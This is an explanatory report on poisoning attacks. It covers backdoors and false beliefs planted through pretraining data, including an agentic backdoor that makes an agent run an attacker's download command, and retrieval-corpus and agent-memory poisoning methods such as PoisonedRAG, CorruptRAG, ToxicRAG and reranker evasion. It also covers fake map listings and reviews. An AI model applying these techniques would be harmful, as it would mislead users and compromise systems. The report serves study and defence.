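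Souly and colleagues' result has two limits. The behaviours they planted, gibberish and a change of language, are simple and low-stakes, and Anthropic points out that earlier work found it harder to plant flaws in code or to get past a model's safeguards. Their largest model also had only 13 billion parameters, while the one in the estimate that Vassilev and colleagues cite has 520 billion, 40 times as many. Nobody has shown that 250 documents would be enough to poison a model that large, although the trend from 600 million to 13 billion parameters does not suggest that the number would rise sharply.

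An attack that needs only a small number of poisoned documents is not necessarily easy to carry out. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimate that a comment an attacker tries to post on a random web page has about a 0.13 per cent chance of ending up in a training set. At that rate, an attacker who wanted 250 poisoned documents would need to try about 190,000 pages. Automated software could do this, but website owners may well notice spam on that scale.

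### Planting false beliefs

Many attackers would have no use for a trigger. For example, someone who wants a chatbot to recommend a brand or repeat a false medical claim wants it to do so for every user. Clean training data should counteract this kind of poisoning more than it counteracts poisoning that relies on a trigger, because it probably contains true statements on the same subject.

In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (*Nature Medicine*, 2025), Alber, Yang and colleagues simulated such an attack by implanting false medical information in The Pile, a popular training dataset. Misinformation amounting to 0.001 per cent of the training data was enough to make models give harmful medical answers. In the largest dataset that Souly and colleagues used, that percentage would be 2.6 million tokens, six times as much text as their 250 documents.

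Some medical subjects are probably easier to poison than others. The study's supplement lists how often medical terms occur in The Pile. Terms related to depression, strokes and blood pressure are among the most frequent, and the names of specific medicines are among the rarest. A thousand false articles about a rarely mentioned drug could outnumber the true ones, while the same number about blood pressure would be a small minority. The poisoned share of the text on a subject may therefore be more useful to a developer than the poisoned share of the whole dataset.

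*Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* describes an attack that inserts incorrect biomedical facts into a model by altering 1.1 per cent of its weights. In tests with 1,025 false facts, the model's performance on other biomedical tasks held up. This is model poisoning rather than data poisoning, but it suggests that good results on other questions are weak evidence that the model has not been altered on a particular fact.

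Graf and colleagues planted preferences between rival companies, such as Boeing over Airbus. They trained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on text containing short questions and answers in favour of one company, then checked which company's name the model rated as more probable in 20 new statements. They set the poison as a percentage, but because their larger models trained on more text, the same percentage meant more poison. Working out the number of poisoned tokens from their training budgets gives a different view of the results:

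| Model size (parameters) | Poison rate | Poisoned tokens | Shift towards the planted preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 0.01% | 260,000 | 9.5 points |
| 709 million | 0.001% | 280,000 | 11.1 points |
| 65 million | 0.1% | 2.6 million | 18.6 points |
| 709 million | 0.01% | 2.8 million | 17.6 points |

Similar amounts of poison produce similar shifts, even though the poison's share of the training data differs tenfold. This appears to repeat Souly and colleagues' finding in a case with no trigger. It may hold because web pages rarely compare the two companies directly, so the clean text contains little that contradicts the planted answers. The result may well not extend to a claim that thousands of pages refute.

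A model that repeats a false statement does not necessarily act on it. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) further trained eight existing models on statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin", using 1,000 statements per targeted country. When asked directly, the models preferred the false capital in 95.8 to 100 per cent of cases. The researchers then tested the models in a guessing game, where a fixed program used a model's yes-or-no answers about groups of cities to pick a capital from eight cards. The program picked the false capital in only 2.7 to 21.3 per cent of games, which was 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more than with models given the same training on true statements.

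The game explains part of the gap, because the program can correct any single wrong answer. But the false belief also had less influence on individual answers. On single questions whose answers differ between the true and false capitals, the smallest poisoned model favoured the answer for the false capital 42 per cent of the time, compared with 27 to 29 per cent for clean models.

False training also caused errors that nobody had planted. Gemma-2-9B got the right capital in 88.1 per cent of games after training on true data and 61.7 per cent after training on false data, but choosing the planted capital accounted for only about 10 percentage points of that drop. The model's answers had become a mixture of true and false, which often led it to choose a third city. An attacker who plants one falsehood may therefore also cause mistakes that look like ordinary unreliability. For some facts, models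 passed the direct test, but decisions that depended on those facts shifted towards the false answer.

Tian and Rizoiu also used real misinformation, Facebook posts about the Australian bushfires of 2019–20. The posts reported more than 180 arrests for arson in New South Wales. According to the police, 183 people had faced legal action and 24 had been charged with deliberately lighting fires. After training on the posts, a model asserted that there had been arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers about the fires, compared with 3 after training on corrected versions of the posts and 1 after training on neutral text. Most of the questions did not mention arson. The models could repeat the claim of arson arrests without the false number, so a check for the figure 183 would have missed much of the effect.

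### Whether later training removes the poison

A backdoor planted in pretraining is useful to an attacker only if it survives fine-tuning and, in an agent, further training on tasks that a program can grade. A backdoor meant to stay dormant until a war may have to survive several rounds of updates.

In Souly and colleagues' tests on Pythia, further training on clean text weakened the backdoors only slowly. Every method of mixing in the poison had produced a backdoor that worked almost 100 per cent of the time, but the backdoors faded at different speeds, and the researchers could not say why. In the Llama tests, when the poison came at the start of fine-tuning, training on 100,000 clean examples afterwards reduced the attack success rate to close to zero.

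Training against the planted behaviour worked much faster. Souly and colleagues took models that had learnt to switch to German and, to imitate safety training, fine-tuned them on German questions paired with English answers. About 100 of these examples cut the attack success rate in GPT-3.5-turbo to below 30 per cent, and similar training reduced it almost to zero in Pythia. This test favours the developer because the researchers knew which behaviour to correct. Ordinary safety training includes many examples of refusals, so it works in a similar way on a model that complies with harmful requests, but it is unlikely to include examples that correct a behaviour nobody suspects.

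The evidence on model size is contradictory. After Graf and colleagues fine-tuned their poisoned models on clean conversations, the smallest model kept about 40 per cent of the planted preference, while the two largest kept less than 15 per cent. The larger models had been trained on more poisoned data, so a smaller amount of poison cannot explain the difference.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, found the reverse. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1 per cent was poison, and then trained them on clean data to act as agents that type commands into a computer. The poison was meant to make the agent respond to a trigger by issuing a command that would download and run the attacker's program. With a trigger that could occur naturally in a user's request, the attack success rate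 after all the clean training was 13.1 per cent in the smallest model, 51.9 per cent in the middle one and 92.7 per cent in the largest. Success was low straight after pretraining, when the models had not yet learnt the format in which agents receive requests, and rose once the clean training had taught it to them.

Hu and colleagues' figure of 92.7 per cent is the share of requests for which at least one of the agent's 32 attempts produced the command. If the chance were the same for every request, about 8 per cent per attempt would be enough to reach that figure. They reasonably argue for counting this way because a working agent meets the trigger many times and the attacker needs to succeed only once. At 0.1 per cent, the poison came to 100 million tokens, more than 200 times as much as the 250 documents in Souly and colleagues' study.

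With much less poison the backdoor nearly disappeared. Hu and colleagues reduced the poison to 2,500 documents and used a rarer trigger, which the attacker has to place where the agent will read it. The largest agent then issued the command for 1.4 per cent of requests, again with 32 attempts at each. This result comes from a single training run, and another run with 20 times as much poison scored only 0.8 per cent, so the exact figures are unreliable. By token count, the 2,500 documents held about as much poison as Souly and colleagues' 250. That amount reliably made a freshly trained model produce gibberish, but it had only a faint effect when the behaviour was a specific action and had to survive further training.

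Several differences could explain why larger models kept more of the poison in one study and less in the other. Hu and colleagues planted a fixed response to a trigger, which clean training was not particularly likely to disturb. Graf and colleagues planted a general preference, expressed in questions and answers much like those in the later training. The design of the poison also mattered. When Hu and colleagues wrote their documents as sample conversations, the attack's success rate in the largest agent dropped from 92.7 to 3.2 per cent. Souly and colleagues review older studies with similarly mixed results. One found that backdoors producing gibberish survived later training, while those that bypassed safeguards mostly did not. Another found that backdoors were more likely to survive in larger models, but its researchers had planted them during fine-tuning. Model size alone probably does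 not determine how much of the poison remains, and neither Graf's nor Hu's group tested a model close to the size of a leading commercial one.

A developer running standard tests would not have noticed the poisoning. Hu and colleagues' largest poisoned models averaged 58.5 per cent on general benchmarks after pretraining, and the clean one averaged 58.3 per cent. The poisoned agents almost never issued the attacker's command without the trigger.

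False beliefs are difficult to correct for a different reason. When Tian and Rizoiu retrained their poisoned models on the true capitals, the models again answered direct questions correctly, but their decisions in the game did not fully recover. A developer who corrects a false claim by retraining the model, then checks it by asking the same question again, could wrongly conclude that the repair worked.

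An attacker can also avoid much of the later training by adding the poison after pretraining. In Souly and colleagues' Llama tests, 100 poisoned examples at the end of fine-tuning were enough for the attack to succeed, provided the learning rate was not already near zero. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft security article from November, describes attacks on coding agents at this stage, in which poisoned datasets or model checkpoints can lead to an attacker's code running on the victim's computer. A company that deploys a poisoned checkpoint as downloaded skips the further training that might have removed the backdoor.

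## How poisoned documents steer systems that look things up

A system that uses retrieval-augmented generation looks up passages for each question, so an attacker only needs it to retrieve a poisoned passage when someone asks the targeted question.

### From question to answer

Before anyone asks a question, software cuts each document into passages of limited length, usually called chunks. An encoder, a model trained for this job, turns each passage into a vector, which is a list of several hundred numbers. Texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. When a question arrives, an encoder turns it into a vector as well, and the search component, or retriever, scores the passages against it:

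S(Q, T) = Sim(f_Q(Q), f_T(T))

- Q is the question and T is a passage.
- f_Q and f_T are the encoders for questions and passages, which may be the same program.
- Sim measures how alike two vectors are.

A common choice for Sim is the dot product, which multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds the results. With two-number vectors, a question at (0.8, 0.6) and a passage at (0.9, 0.4) score 0.72 + 0.24 = 0.96. A passage on another subject, at (0.2, 0.9), scores 0.16 + 0.54 = 0.70. Cosine similarity, the other common choice, also divides this sum by the lengths of both vectors, so only their direction affects the score.

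The retriever keeps the k passages with the highest scores, and k is often 5 in experiments. The scores do not depend on who wrote a passage or whether it is true. The software then puts the selected passages into the model's prompt with the question and an instruction to answer from them.

### Being fetched and being believed

In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) derived two conditions that a poisoned text must meet. The retrieval condition is that the text scores highly enough to be among the k passages the system retrieves. The generation condition is that the model gives the attacker's answer when it has the text as context. The researchers gave each text two parts, one for each condition. The first part resembled the question, and the second, written by a language model, asserted the false answer.

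Texts that met only the retrieval condition almost always failed. On one set of questions, the retriever fetched them every time, but the model gave the attacker's answer in only 3 per cent of cases. Texts that asserted the false answer, with nothing added to help the search, succeeded 69 per cent of the time, even though they made up just under half of the top five results. On a second set of questions, they succeeded every time. An ordinary false article may therefore need no technical tuning if its wording happens to match what people ask.

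Zou and colleagues tested the full attack on three public collections of questions, each with its own corpus. Natural Questions has 2.7 million passages from Wikipedia, HotpotQA has 5.2 million, also from Wikipedia, and MS-MARCO has 8.8 million from web pages. They picked 100 questions with short factual answers from each collection and planted five poisoned texts per question. The attacker could not see the corpus or query the model and, in the black-box version, knew nothing about the retriever. With Google's PaLM 2 as the model, the black-box attack succeeded for 97 per cent of the questions from Natural Questions, 99 per cent from HotpotQA and 91 per cent from MS-MARCO. Across eight models, success rates ranged from 88 to 99 per cent. Without the attack, the PaLM 2 system answered 70 to 83 per cent of the questions correctly.

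These figures are slightly too high, because the researchers counted a success whenever the false answer appeared anywhere in the reply. One reply named the wrong composer of *The Phantom of the Opera* "in an alternate universe" and then gave the right one. When people checked the replies, GPT-4's figure on Natural Questions fell from 97 to 92 per cent.

Five texts in 2.7 million are less than 0.0002 per cent of the corpus, but the poison rate is a poor measure of risk here because a poisoned text competes only with the few genuine passages that score well for the same question. When Zou and colleagues repeated the attack on 21 million passages from Wikipedia, it still succeeded 94 to 100 per cent of the time. Among 1,000 other questions, the retriever fetched a poisoned text for 0.3 per cent, and none of the answers changed, so ordinary tests would probably miss the attack, as they miss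 backdoors.

### How the balance tips

Suppose someone asks when a bridge opened. The true answer is 1932, and the attacker wants the system to say 1935. Of the five highest-ranked genuine passages, the first and third say 1932, and the other three describe the bridge without giving a date. Every poisoned passage says 1935 and ranks above the genuine ones, so each one pushes the lowest-ranked remaining genuine passage out of the top five. The table's last column gives the results Zou and colleagues measured on Natural Questions with the same number of poisoned passages among the five.

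| Passages giving 1935 | Passages giving 1932 | Passages giving no year | Measured attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 48% |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 76% |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 84% |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 90% |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 100% |

In the tests, a single poisoned passage among five produced the false answer almost half the time, although a model that followed the majority would reject it if two other passages gave the true answer. This happens partly because genuine passages often do not contain the answer, while the poisoned passage always addresses the question directly. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) examined the top five passages for 50 questions from the Natural Questions dataset and found that most questions had fewer than three relevant passages.

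Fetching more passages brings back some of the true evidence. With k set to 50, five poisoned texts can make up at most a tenth of what the model receives, and the attack's success rate on HotpotQA fell to 41 per cent. Munir, Ononto and colleagues (2026), in *TRIS*, ran the same kind of attack with the same k and got 87 per cent on HotpotQA and 64 to 67 per cent on the other two collections. They used a different model, GPT-3.5-turbo, and a subset of the corpus, so the gap is hard to interpret. Even 41 per cent is a high success rate when at most a tenth of the passages are poisoned, and an attacker can respond to a larger k by planting more texts.

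### Attacks with a single document

Planting five texts per question takes work and leaves a detectable pattern. *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), for instance, describes a method that looks for one influential answer recurring across the fetched documents, which a single poisoned document would not produce.

Zhang and colleagues' CorruptRAG attack uses one poisoned text per question. The text mentions the correct answer but presents it as out of date. Across four OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5-turbo to GPT-4o, the attack succeeded 84 to 98 per cent of the time, compared with 52 to 83 per cent for the black-box version of PoisonedRAG when limited to one text. The researchers also tested a language model as a filter for attacks on the Natural Questions dataset. It caught 95 per cent of the prompt-injection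 attacks but only 10 per cent of CorruptRAG's, which make a false claim and contain no explicit instruction.

In *One Shot Dominance*, Chang, Li and colleagues argue that earlier attacks either need several documents or work only on simple questions. Their attack, AuthChain, uses one document that contains a chain of supporting evidence and signs of authority. *ToxicRAG* (Lu, Li and colleagues, September 2026) takes this approach further by writing each poisoned document as the story of a correction. The document acknowledges the accepted answer, describes invented events that overturned it, and lists institutions that supposedly accept the new answer.

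Lu and colleagues compared the attacks on four small open models, with one document per question for each attack. ToxicRAG succeeded 61 to 91 per cent of the time, AuthChain 53 to 83 per cent and PoisonedRAG 22 to 46 per cent. ToxicRAG won or tied in every comparison, but the test favoured all the attacks. For the Natural Questions dataset, the researchers indexed only 115 to 127 genuine passages instead of 2.7 million and added 100 poisoned documents, so nearly half of the corpus was poisoned. ToxicRAG also scored 88 per cent in one table of the paper and 71 per cent in another, with the same model, retriever and stated settings. Its lead over the next-best attack was never more than 11 points, which is smaller than that 17-point difference, so the order of the attacks remains uncertain.

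The comparison suggests that once the retriever has found a poisoned document, the way the document argues its claim can matter more than whether it ranks first. On Natural Questions, a poisoned document came first in the search results for 90 per cent of questions under PoisonedRAG and 47 per cent under ToxicRAG. Yet with one of the models, PoisonedRAG succeeded 32 per cent of the time and ToxicRAG 88 per cent. The ranking figures are rough because they also count poisoned documents written for other questions.

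CorruptRAG and ToxicRAG both imitate a legitimate update, which is difficult to guard against. Developers add retrieval partly to give a model information newer than its training data, such as the name of a new chief executive. A model that ignored every document contradicting its training data would resist these attacks, but it would also keep naming the old chief executive.

### Opinions, pictures, graphs and memory

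An attacker may want to change an answer's slant without changing its facts. *Topic-FlipRAG* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) targets a whole topic instead of a single question. *Confundo* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes this attack as making small edits to documents to add words that express a stance. Fact-checking is a poor defence because a slanted document need not contain a false statement. It is also harder to tell whether such an attack has succeeded, because someone has to judge how slanted an answer is.

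Confundo is a language model that Hu, Jiang and colleagues trained to write poisoned text for several purposes. Under realistic conditions, it was up to six times as effective at shifting opinions as attacks designed for that purpose, and up to 1.68 times as effective at getting systems to repeat false facts. The larger ratio may be partly due to the older opinion attacks performing badly under those conditions.

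Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, reviewed 64 papers on attacks published up to April 2026, and 42 of them mainly concern material planted in the store before the search takes place. Some of these attacks make the system refuse to answer, and others work only when the question contains a trigger. The store itself also varies:

- **Pictures.** Some systems fetch images as well as text. A genuine photograph with a false caption could then serve as evidence for a false answer about where an event took place.
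- **Knowledge graphs.** A knowledge graph stores facts as links, such as "factory A belongs to company B" and "company B is based in country C". Someone who changes the first link also changes the answer to the question of which country the factory's owner is based in, although no record states that answer.
- **Agent memory.** An agent can search its saved notes much as it would search documents. The survey describes attacks that plant records in this memory to influence the agent's later plans and actions, so the damage may be something the agent does, with no false answer for a person to notice.
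- **Code.** Systems that help programmers look up examples and documentation. Attackers have poisoned these, too, to steer the code that the model writes.

### How realistic the tests are

Most of these experiments begin with the poisoned document already in the corpus. Lu and colleagues say they did not study whether a real system would let an attacker add one. A Wikipedia edit, a planted web page or an employee's upload could each introduce a poisoned document, but the success rates do not include the chance that an editor removes the text first.

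The attacker in the main tests also knows the question in advance, usually word for word. When Zou and colleagues had GPT-4 rephrase each question in five ways, the success rate fell from 97 to 87 per cent on Natural Questions and from 91 to 79 per cent on MS-MARCO. Hu, Jiang and colleagues found that slight rephrasing cut the effectiveness of existing attacks by as much as half, so the loss evidently depends on the attack and the system. It may matter little for commercial questions, because an attacker can easily guess how people ask for a locksmith in a particular town. Xu and colleagues counted 31 of the 64 attack papers as covering attacks on unknown future questions or records, though this figure includes attacks that extract private data.

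Chunking causes another problem for attackers. In a long document, a cut may fall in the middle of the poisoned text, leaving the part that attracts the retriever in one chunk and the false answer in another. Hu, Jiang and colleagues point out that many test corpora consist of documents too short to need cutting. When they tested existing attacks with chunking, the attacks became much weaker. Confundo is trained to write poison that survives unknown cuts, so the weakness of older attacks does not show that a system is secure.

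Many commercial systems also include a reranker, a slower and more precise model that reorders the retriever's candidates before the language model receives them. Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough*, trained rerankers only on unpoisoned data and tested them on 500 questions from the Natural Questions dataset. One reranker reduced the success rate of PoisonedRAG from 73 to 35 per cent and that of the simpler version of CorruptRAG from 86 to 3 per cent.

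The reranker may not account for all of the improvement, because Yang and colleagues added the target question to every candidate before reranking. Many poisoned texts score well because they contain that question, so adding it to every text cancelled their advantage. The figure for plain false statements, which never had that advantage, fell only from 37 to 28 per cent. The reranker was much better at removing texts that looked like attacks than texts that were merely untrue. The researchers then designed a stronger attack that gets past rerankers by writing more coherent text and changing about 1 per cent of it.

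A reranker still scores documents by relevance and ignores the source's reputation. A search engine that favours established sites would be less likely to return a page from an unknown site, although an attacker who edited a respected site would benefit from its standing. These laboratory tests cannot measure the effect of a site's reputation. Lu and colleagues, for example, did not submit any of their documents to a public search engine.

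Many of the tests also included little evidence to compete with the poisoned text. When Zhang and colleagues tried a defence that strengthens the evidence for the correct answer, PoisonedRAG's success rate on Natural Questions fell from 69 to 14 per cent, but CorruptRAG's fell only from 97 to 80 per cent. This is probably because a text that calls the accepted answer outdated also gives the model a reason to discount the passages that support it. It is therefore risky to assume that a well-documented fact is safe from poisoning.

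Systems that do more than one simple search were somewhat harder to poison. When Zou and colleagues tested two designs that check the quality of the fetched passages or of the model's own answer, the attack succeeded 70 to 87 per cent of the time. Against an agent that could search repeatedly before answering, it succeeded 72, 58 and 52 per cent of the time on the three collections.

It is less clear whether stronger models resist these attacks. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, the simpler version of CorruptRAG succeeded 84 to 89 per cent of the time against GPT-4o and 92 to 98 per cent against the smaller GPT-4o-mini, but 94 to 97 per cent against GPT-4-turbo, which is also a large model. *InceptionRAG* (September 2026) used Gemini-2.0-Flash as its main target and included newer models such as Grok-4-Fast-Reasoning and Qwen-3.5-plus. None of these studies tested the strongest models of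 late 2026. Those models may be better at detecting a suspicious document, but they still depend on retrieved text for anything that happened after their training, so they have little to check a plausible false claim about a recent event against.

### Speed and removal

A poisoned document can affect answers as soon as the system has indexed it. A company document store that indexes uploads as they arrive could return it within minutes. A web index could return it within hours of a crawler's visit, though crawlers take much longer to reach some sites. Poisoned training data has no effect until a developer has collected it, trained a model on it and released the model, which can take many months.

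Attackers also have more control over the result when they poison a retrieval source than when they poison pretraining data. Someone who plants a document in a public corpus can ask the system the target question, see whether the answer has changed, and rewrite the document if it has not. Someone who poisons pretraining data may get only one attempt per model. Zou and colleagues also point out that compromising a large technology company's model is difficult, and that poisoning the corpus does not require changing the model.

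A poisoned retrieval system is also easier to repair than a poisoned model, because deleting the document from the index usually stops the false answer. If the system records the passages behind each answer, an investigator can trace a false answer to its source. A trained model contains no such record, so a developer may not know which behaviour to correct.

Deleting one document is not always enough. Other websites may have copied the text, and the retriever may fetch a copy instead. The system may have stored the false answer to avoid generating it again, and an agent may have written the claim into its own notes. The operator has to find all of these, and people who have already acted on the answer may never learn that it was wrong.

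Planting documents is faster than putting a backdoor in a model, but the effect is narrower and less durable. Attacks such as PoisonedRAG need at least one text for each question and affect only the systems that search the poisoned corpus, for as long as the text stays there. A backdoor remains in the model wherever it is installed, including on computers with no internet connection. A planted document would suit someone who needs a false answer during one week of an election campaign. To attack a model that runs without looking anything up, the attacker has to poison the training data or tamper with the model itself.

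## False listings and manipulated rankings on maps

Fraudsters were planting false listings in online maps long before chatbots were common. In *Spam In, Garbage Out*, Blumenthal (2017) recalls large numbers of false listings on Google Maps, for florists in September 2008 and for locksmiths soon afterwards.

### Why invented addresses pay

Google tells business owners that local rankings depend mainly on relevance, distance and prominence. Relevance is how well a business's profile matches the search, and distance is how far the business is from the searcher. Prominence is how well known the business is, which Google judges partly from reviews and links on other websites. Google keeps the details of the ranking formula secret.

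A dishonest business can fake relevance, prominence and distance. To seem more relevant, it can add search terms to its name. MarTech's *Millions of fake Google Maps listings hurt real business and consumers* describes an experiment in which this raised a listing by more than nine places on average. The business can also buy reviews to seem more prominent. To seem closer to searchers, it can list an extra address, which costs little if no customer will visit it.

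Suppose three honest locksmiths work along a 12-kilometre road, at kilometres 2, 6 and 10, and the map shows each searcher only the nearest one. If searches come evenly from the whole road, each locksmith gets a third of them. A newcomer with one listing at kilometre 5 would get a sixth. With six listings, at kilometres 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11, the newcomer would get three-quarters, and the honest three would share the rest. Real rankings also depend on relevance and prominence, but an extra address still brings in searches from the area around it.

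Locksmiths can profit from a fake listing because they drive to the customer, who may never learn that the listed shop does not exist. A restaurant would gain little, because diners would arrive at an empty address. According to Hawkins, in *Is Google really keeping fake listings off Google Maps?*, Google made closeness to the searcher the most important ranking factor in 2016, which increased the incentive to invent locations. One marketer told MarTech that the ranking favours street addresses so heavily that even legitimate firms with no need for an office set up false ones to compete.

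### Inside Google's suspended listings

*Pinning Down Abuse on Google Maps* (Huang, Grundman and colleagues, 2017) uses Google's records of more than 100,000 listings that appeared on Maps between June 2014 and September 2015 and that the company suspended for abuse. Four of the seven researchers worked at Google. The listings were the 15.3 per cent of detected abusive registrations that Google had not stopped before users saw them.

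Listings were suspended a median of 8.6 days after they were created. *Pinning Down Abuse on Google Maps*, UC San Diego's news article about the study, calls this an average, but because the figure is a median, some listings could have stayed up for many months. At least 40.3 per cent of the listings were for on-call trades, including 25.7 per cent for locksmiths alone. At least another 12.7 per cent were for places that customers visit, such as hotels and restaurants.

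Google checked a new listing by posting a card to its address. The card carried a code, which the person registering the business typed into a web form. This proved that someone could collect mail at the address, but not that a business operated there. Some fraudsters rented mailboxes at UPS stores, which accounted for 13 per cent of the abusive US listings that Google had checked by post. Others invented suite numbers and received many cards at one building. A quarter of these abusive listings came from addresses that had been used for ten or more listings, compared with 1 per cent of legitimate ones.

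The fraudsters then changed the listing's address. Google let businesses correct or change an address without a second postcard in some circumstances, to spare honest owners the trouble. Huang and colleagues found that 80.4 per cent of abusive locksmith listings had changed postcode after the postcard check, compared with 9.7 per cent of active ones. One locksmith was listed in Yadkinville, North Carolina, but Google had sent the postcard to a UPS store in White Plains, New York. Some fraudsters also registered as an innocuous business, such as a restaurant, and switched to locksmith later.

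Fraudsters used a different method to take over the listings of real hotels and restaurants. They claimed the listing online, waited for the postcard to reach the business, then phoned and talked an employee into reading out the code on it. Google also verified claims with an automated call that gave the code to a number already on the listing, but fraudsters could get round this by tricking the owner into passing the code on.

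The two frauds made money differently. A fake locksmith quoted a low price by phone and demanded much more once the job was done. Someone who had taken over a restaurant's listing linked it to a booking or ordering site and charged the restaurant a commission on each sale, though the customer still got the meal.

Huang and colleagues also counted impressions, the number of times a listing appeared in search results. Abusive listings received 0.5 per cent of all impressions in the United States. Food and hotel listings accounted for 53.5 per cent of these abusive impressions, while locksmiths and other contractors accounted for 3.5 per cent. Deceptive contractors therefore received about one in every 5,700 impressions overall.

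On a typical day, 42.7 per cent of US locksmith listings were abusive, but these listings received only 11.1 per cent of locksmith impressions, which suggests that many of them ranked too low for people to see. The problem was worse in some places than others. In West Harrison, New York, 83.3 per cent of the results for locksmiths were abusive, compared with 15.6 per cent in New York City.

### The dispute over 0.5 per cent

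Announcing the results for Google, Grundman and Thomas (2017) wrote in *Keeping fake listings off Google Maps* that "fewer than 0.5% of local searches lead to fake listings". But the study had measured impressions, and one search usually produces several. If every search shows three listings, at most one of them fake, and 0.5 per cent of impressions are fake, then 1.5 per cent of searches include a fake.

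Hawkins, who runs a local-search agency, and Blumenthal, another specialist in the field, raised the more serious objection that the figure covers only the fakes Google caught. A fake listing that Google never suspended was counted as a legitimate business. Google's statement that it disables 85 per cent of fake listings before they appear has the same problem, because the percentage is a share of those it detects. Hawkins described a law firm with two lawyers and more than 20 listings at rented virtual offices. Google's support staff reviewed the case and left all the listings up.

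Huang and colleagues acknowledge in their paper that they cannot estimate how many abusive listings Google overlooked. They explain that a street photograph may be out of date and cannot show whether, for example, Suite 456 exists. If a locksmith's listing has only a phone number, the only sure test is to hire the locksmith and find out whether he has a licence. Nobody can check millions of listings in person.

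Blumenthal cites San Diego as evidence of how much Google missed. The company introduced a stricter check for plumbers there in November 2016, and 89 per cent of their listings disappeared from view. He assumes that most of them were fake. Some may have belonged to real plumbers who had not yet passed the check, and Google probably chose plumbers because the trade had a bad record, so the figure is weak evidence about businesses in general. Still, it is hard to reconcile with the study, in which only 0.7 per cent of listings for contractors other than locksmiths were abusive on a typical day.

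The 0.5 per cent comes from Google's actual counts of impressions. Blumenthal also objects that the researchers assumed people see every listing equally often, which would understate the reach of fakes with well-chosen names, but they made that assumption for a separate estimate, the share of listings that were abusive on a given day. The 0.5 per cent is best read as a minimum, and nobody outside Google can say how much higher the true figure was. Huang, who was a paid Google intern at the time, later described the work as "eyeballing in a scientific manner", according to MarTech.

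In 2019 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Google Maps carried about 11 million false listings, with hundreds of thousands more appearing every month. This conflicts less with the study than it seems to, because even millions of false listings can receive few impressions.

### Invented reviews

In 2017 the journalist Oobah Butler registered his garden shed in south London with the travel site Tripadvisor as a restaurant, "The Shed at Dulwich". He gave no full address, listed it as appointment-only and posted pictures of dishes made partly from household products. Friends and acquaintances wrote the reviews. The shed rose from near the bottom of a list of more than 18,000 London restaurants to first place that November without having served a meal.

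Tripadvisor replied that the test was unrealistic because only journalists have a reason to invent a restaurant. That is largely true, since a false address is less useful to a restaurant than to a locksmith. But many real restaurants have a reason to buy reviews, and Butler's fake reviews passed the site's checks for months.

Some people sell reviews as a service. In *Google LLC v. Pondit*, a case in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Google alleged that a man in Bangladesh had run a website selling five-star ratings and that accounts linked to it had posted more than 1,000 false reviews. The court's 2025 report describes one account that allegedly reviewed three psychics, two water damage repair services, a car company and a gold buyer, in six cities, within three days. The defendant never appeared, so the court took these allegations as true without testing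 them.

False reviews can also support false listings. *We're taking legal action to stop fake review scams* describes a 2023 lawsuit in which Google accused one person of creating more than 350 fraudulent profiles and trying to bolster them with more than 14,000 fake reviews. That is about 40 reviews per profile, more than many honest small firms have.

### Google's recent figures and the courts

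Google publishes yearly totals of what it blocks or removes. The 2020 figures below come from Google's *A look at how we tackle fake and fraudulent contributed content*, the 2024 figures from Leader (2025), *New ways AI helps keep business information trustworthy*, and the 2025 figures from Samantaray (2026), *New ways we’re protecting businesses on Maps*.

| Year | Fake business profiles | Reviews that broke the rules | Edits that broke the rules or were inaccurate |
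|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | nearly 3 million | 55 million | not given |
| 2024 | over 12 million | over 240 million | over 70 million |
| 2025 | over 13 million | over 292 million | 79 million |

The totals count only what Google caught, the same weakness critics found in the 2017 study, so a rise could mean more fraud, better detection or both. They do show that the effort to plant false data is large, since in 2025 Google blocked or removed more than one review for every four it published.

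Specialists who report false listings have not noticed much improvement. Hawkins (2026), in *Google Maps Spam Is Out of Control*, writes that false listings are still widespread, tend to come back after removal, and have become harder to fight. She says this is mainly because businesses now legally rename themselves after popular search terms. A firm legally named "Best Plumber Boston" breaks no naming rule but gets the same advantage as one that lied about its name. Her agency sells help with local rankings, so it has an interest in the problem, but it also sees many listings.

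Google has moved some of its checks to AI. Leader describes a model, trained using the company's Gemini system, that flags suspicious edits, such as one that changes a café into a plumber. Huang and colleagues found much the same trick in listings from 2014 and 2015. According to Samantaray, Gemini now blocks some bad edits before they go live, and Google emails owners about important changes to their profiles so they can review them first.

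Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Maps Phone Number in Photo Scam* (2026) reports that scammers upload photos showing their own phone number to other companies' listings. The listing's official number stays the same, so checking for edits to that number would not detect the scam.

Google also sues over fake listings, and in March 2025 it took action against an alleged network behind more than 10,000 of them, after a Texas business reported that an unlicensed locksmith was impersonating it. Some listings were for invented companies and others were real profiles that the network had hijacked, according to CBS News' *Google finds 10,000 fake listings on Google Maps*. Many were in what Google calls "duress verticals", services such as towing that people need in a hurry. In some cases the caller dialled a real company's number and a referral service diverted the call to the scammers. The trade's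 view, according to Locksmith Ledger's *Is Google Finally Taking Some Action?* (2025), is that getting help from Google has been about as hard as fighting the scammers.

The law is clearer about people who write false reviews than about companies that publish them. In the Pondit case, the magistrate judge found that Google had adequate claims for breach of its terms of service and under California's unfair competition law. Mealey's *Injunction Issued Against Website User Accused Of Posting Fake Google Reviews* (2025) reports a permanent injunction that August in what appears to be the same case. An injunction may have little effect on someone who lives abroad and ignored the lawsuit. Since October 2024, a US federal rule has also prohibited buying and selling fake reviews, with civil penalties for knowing violations.

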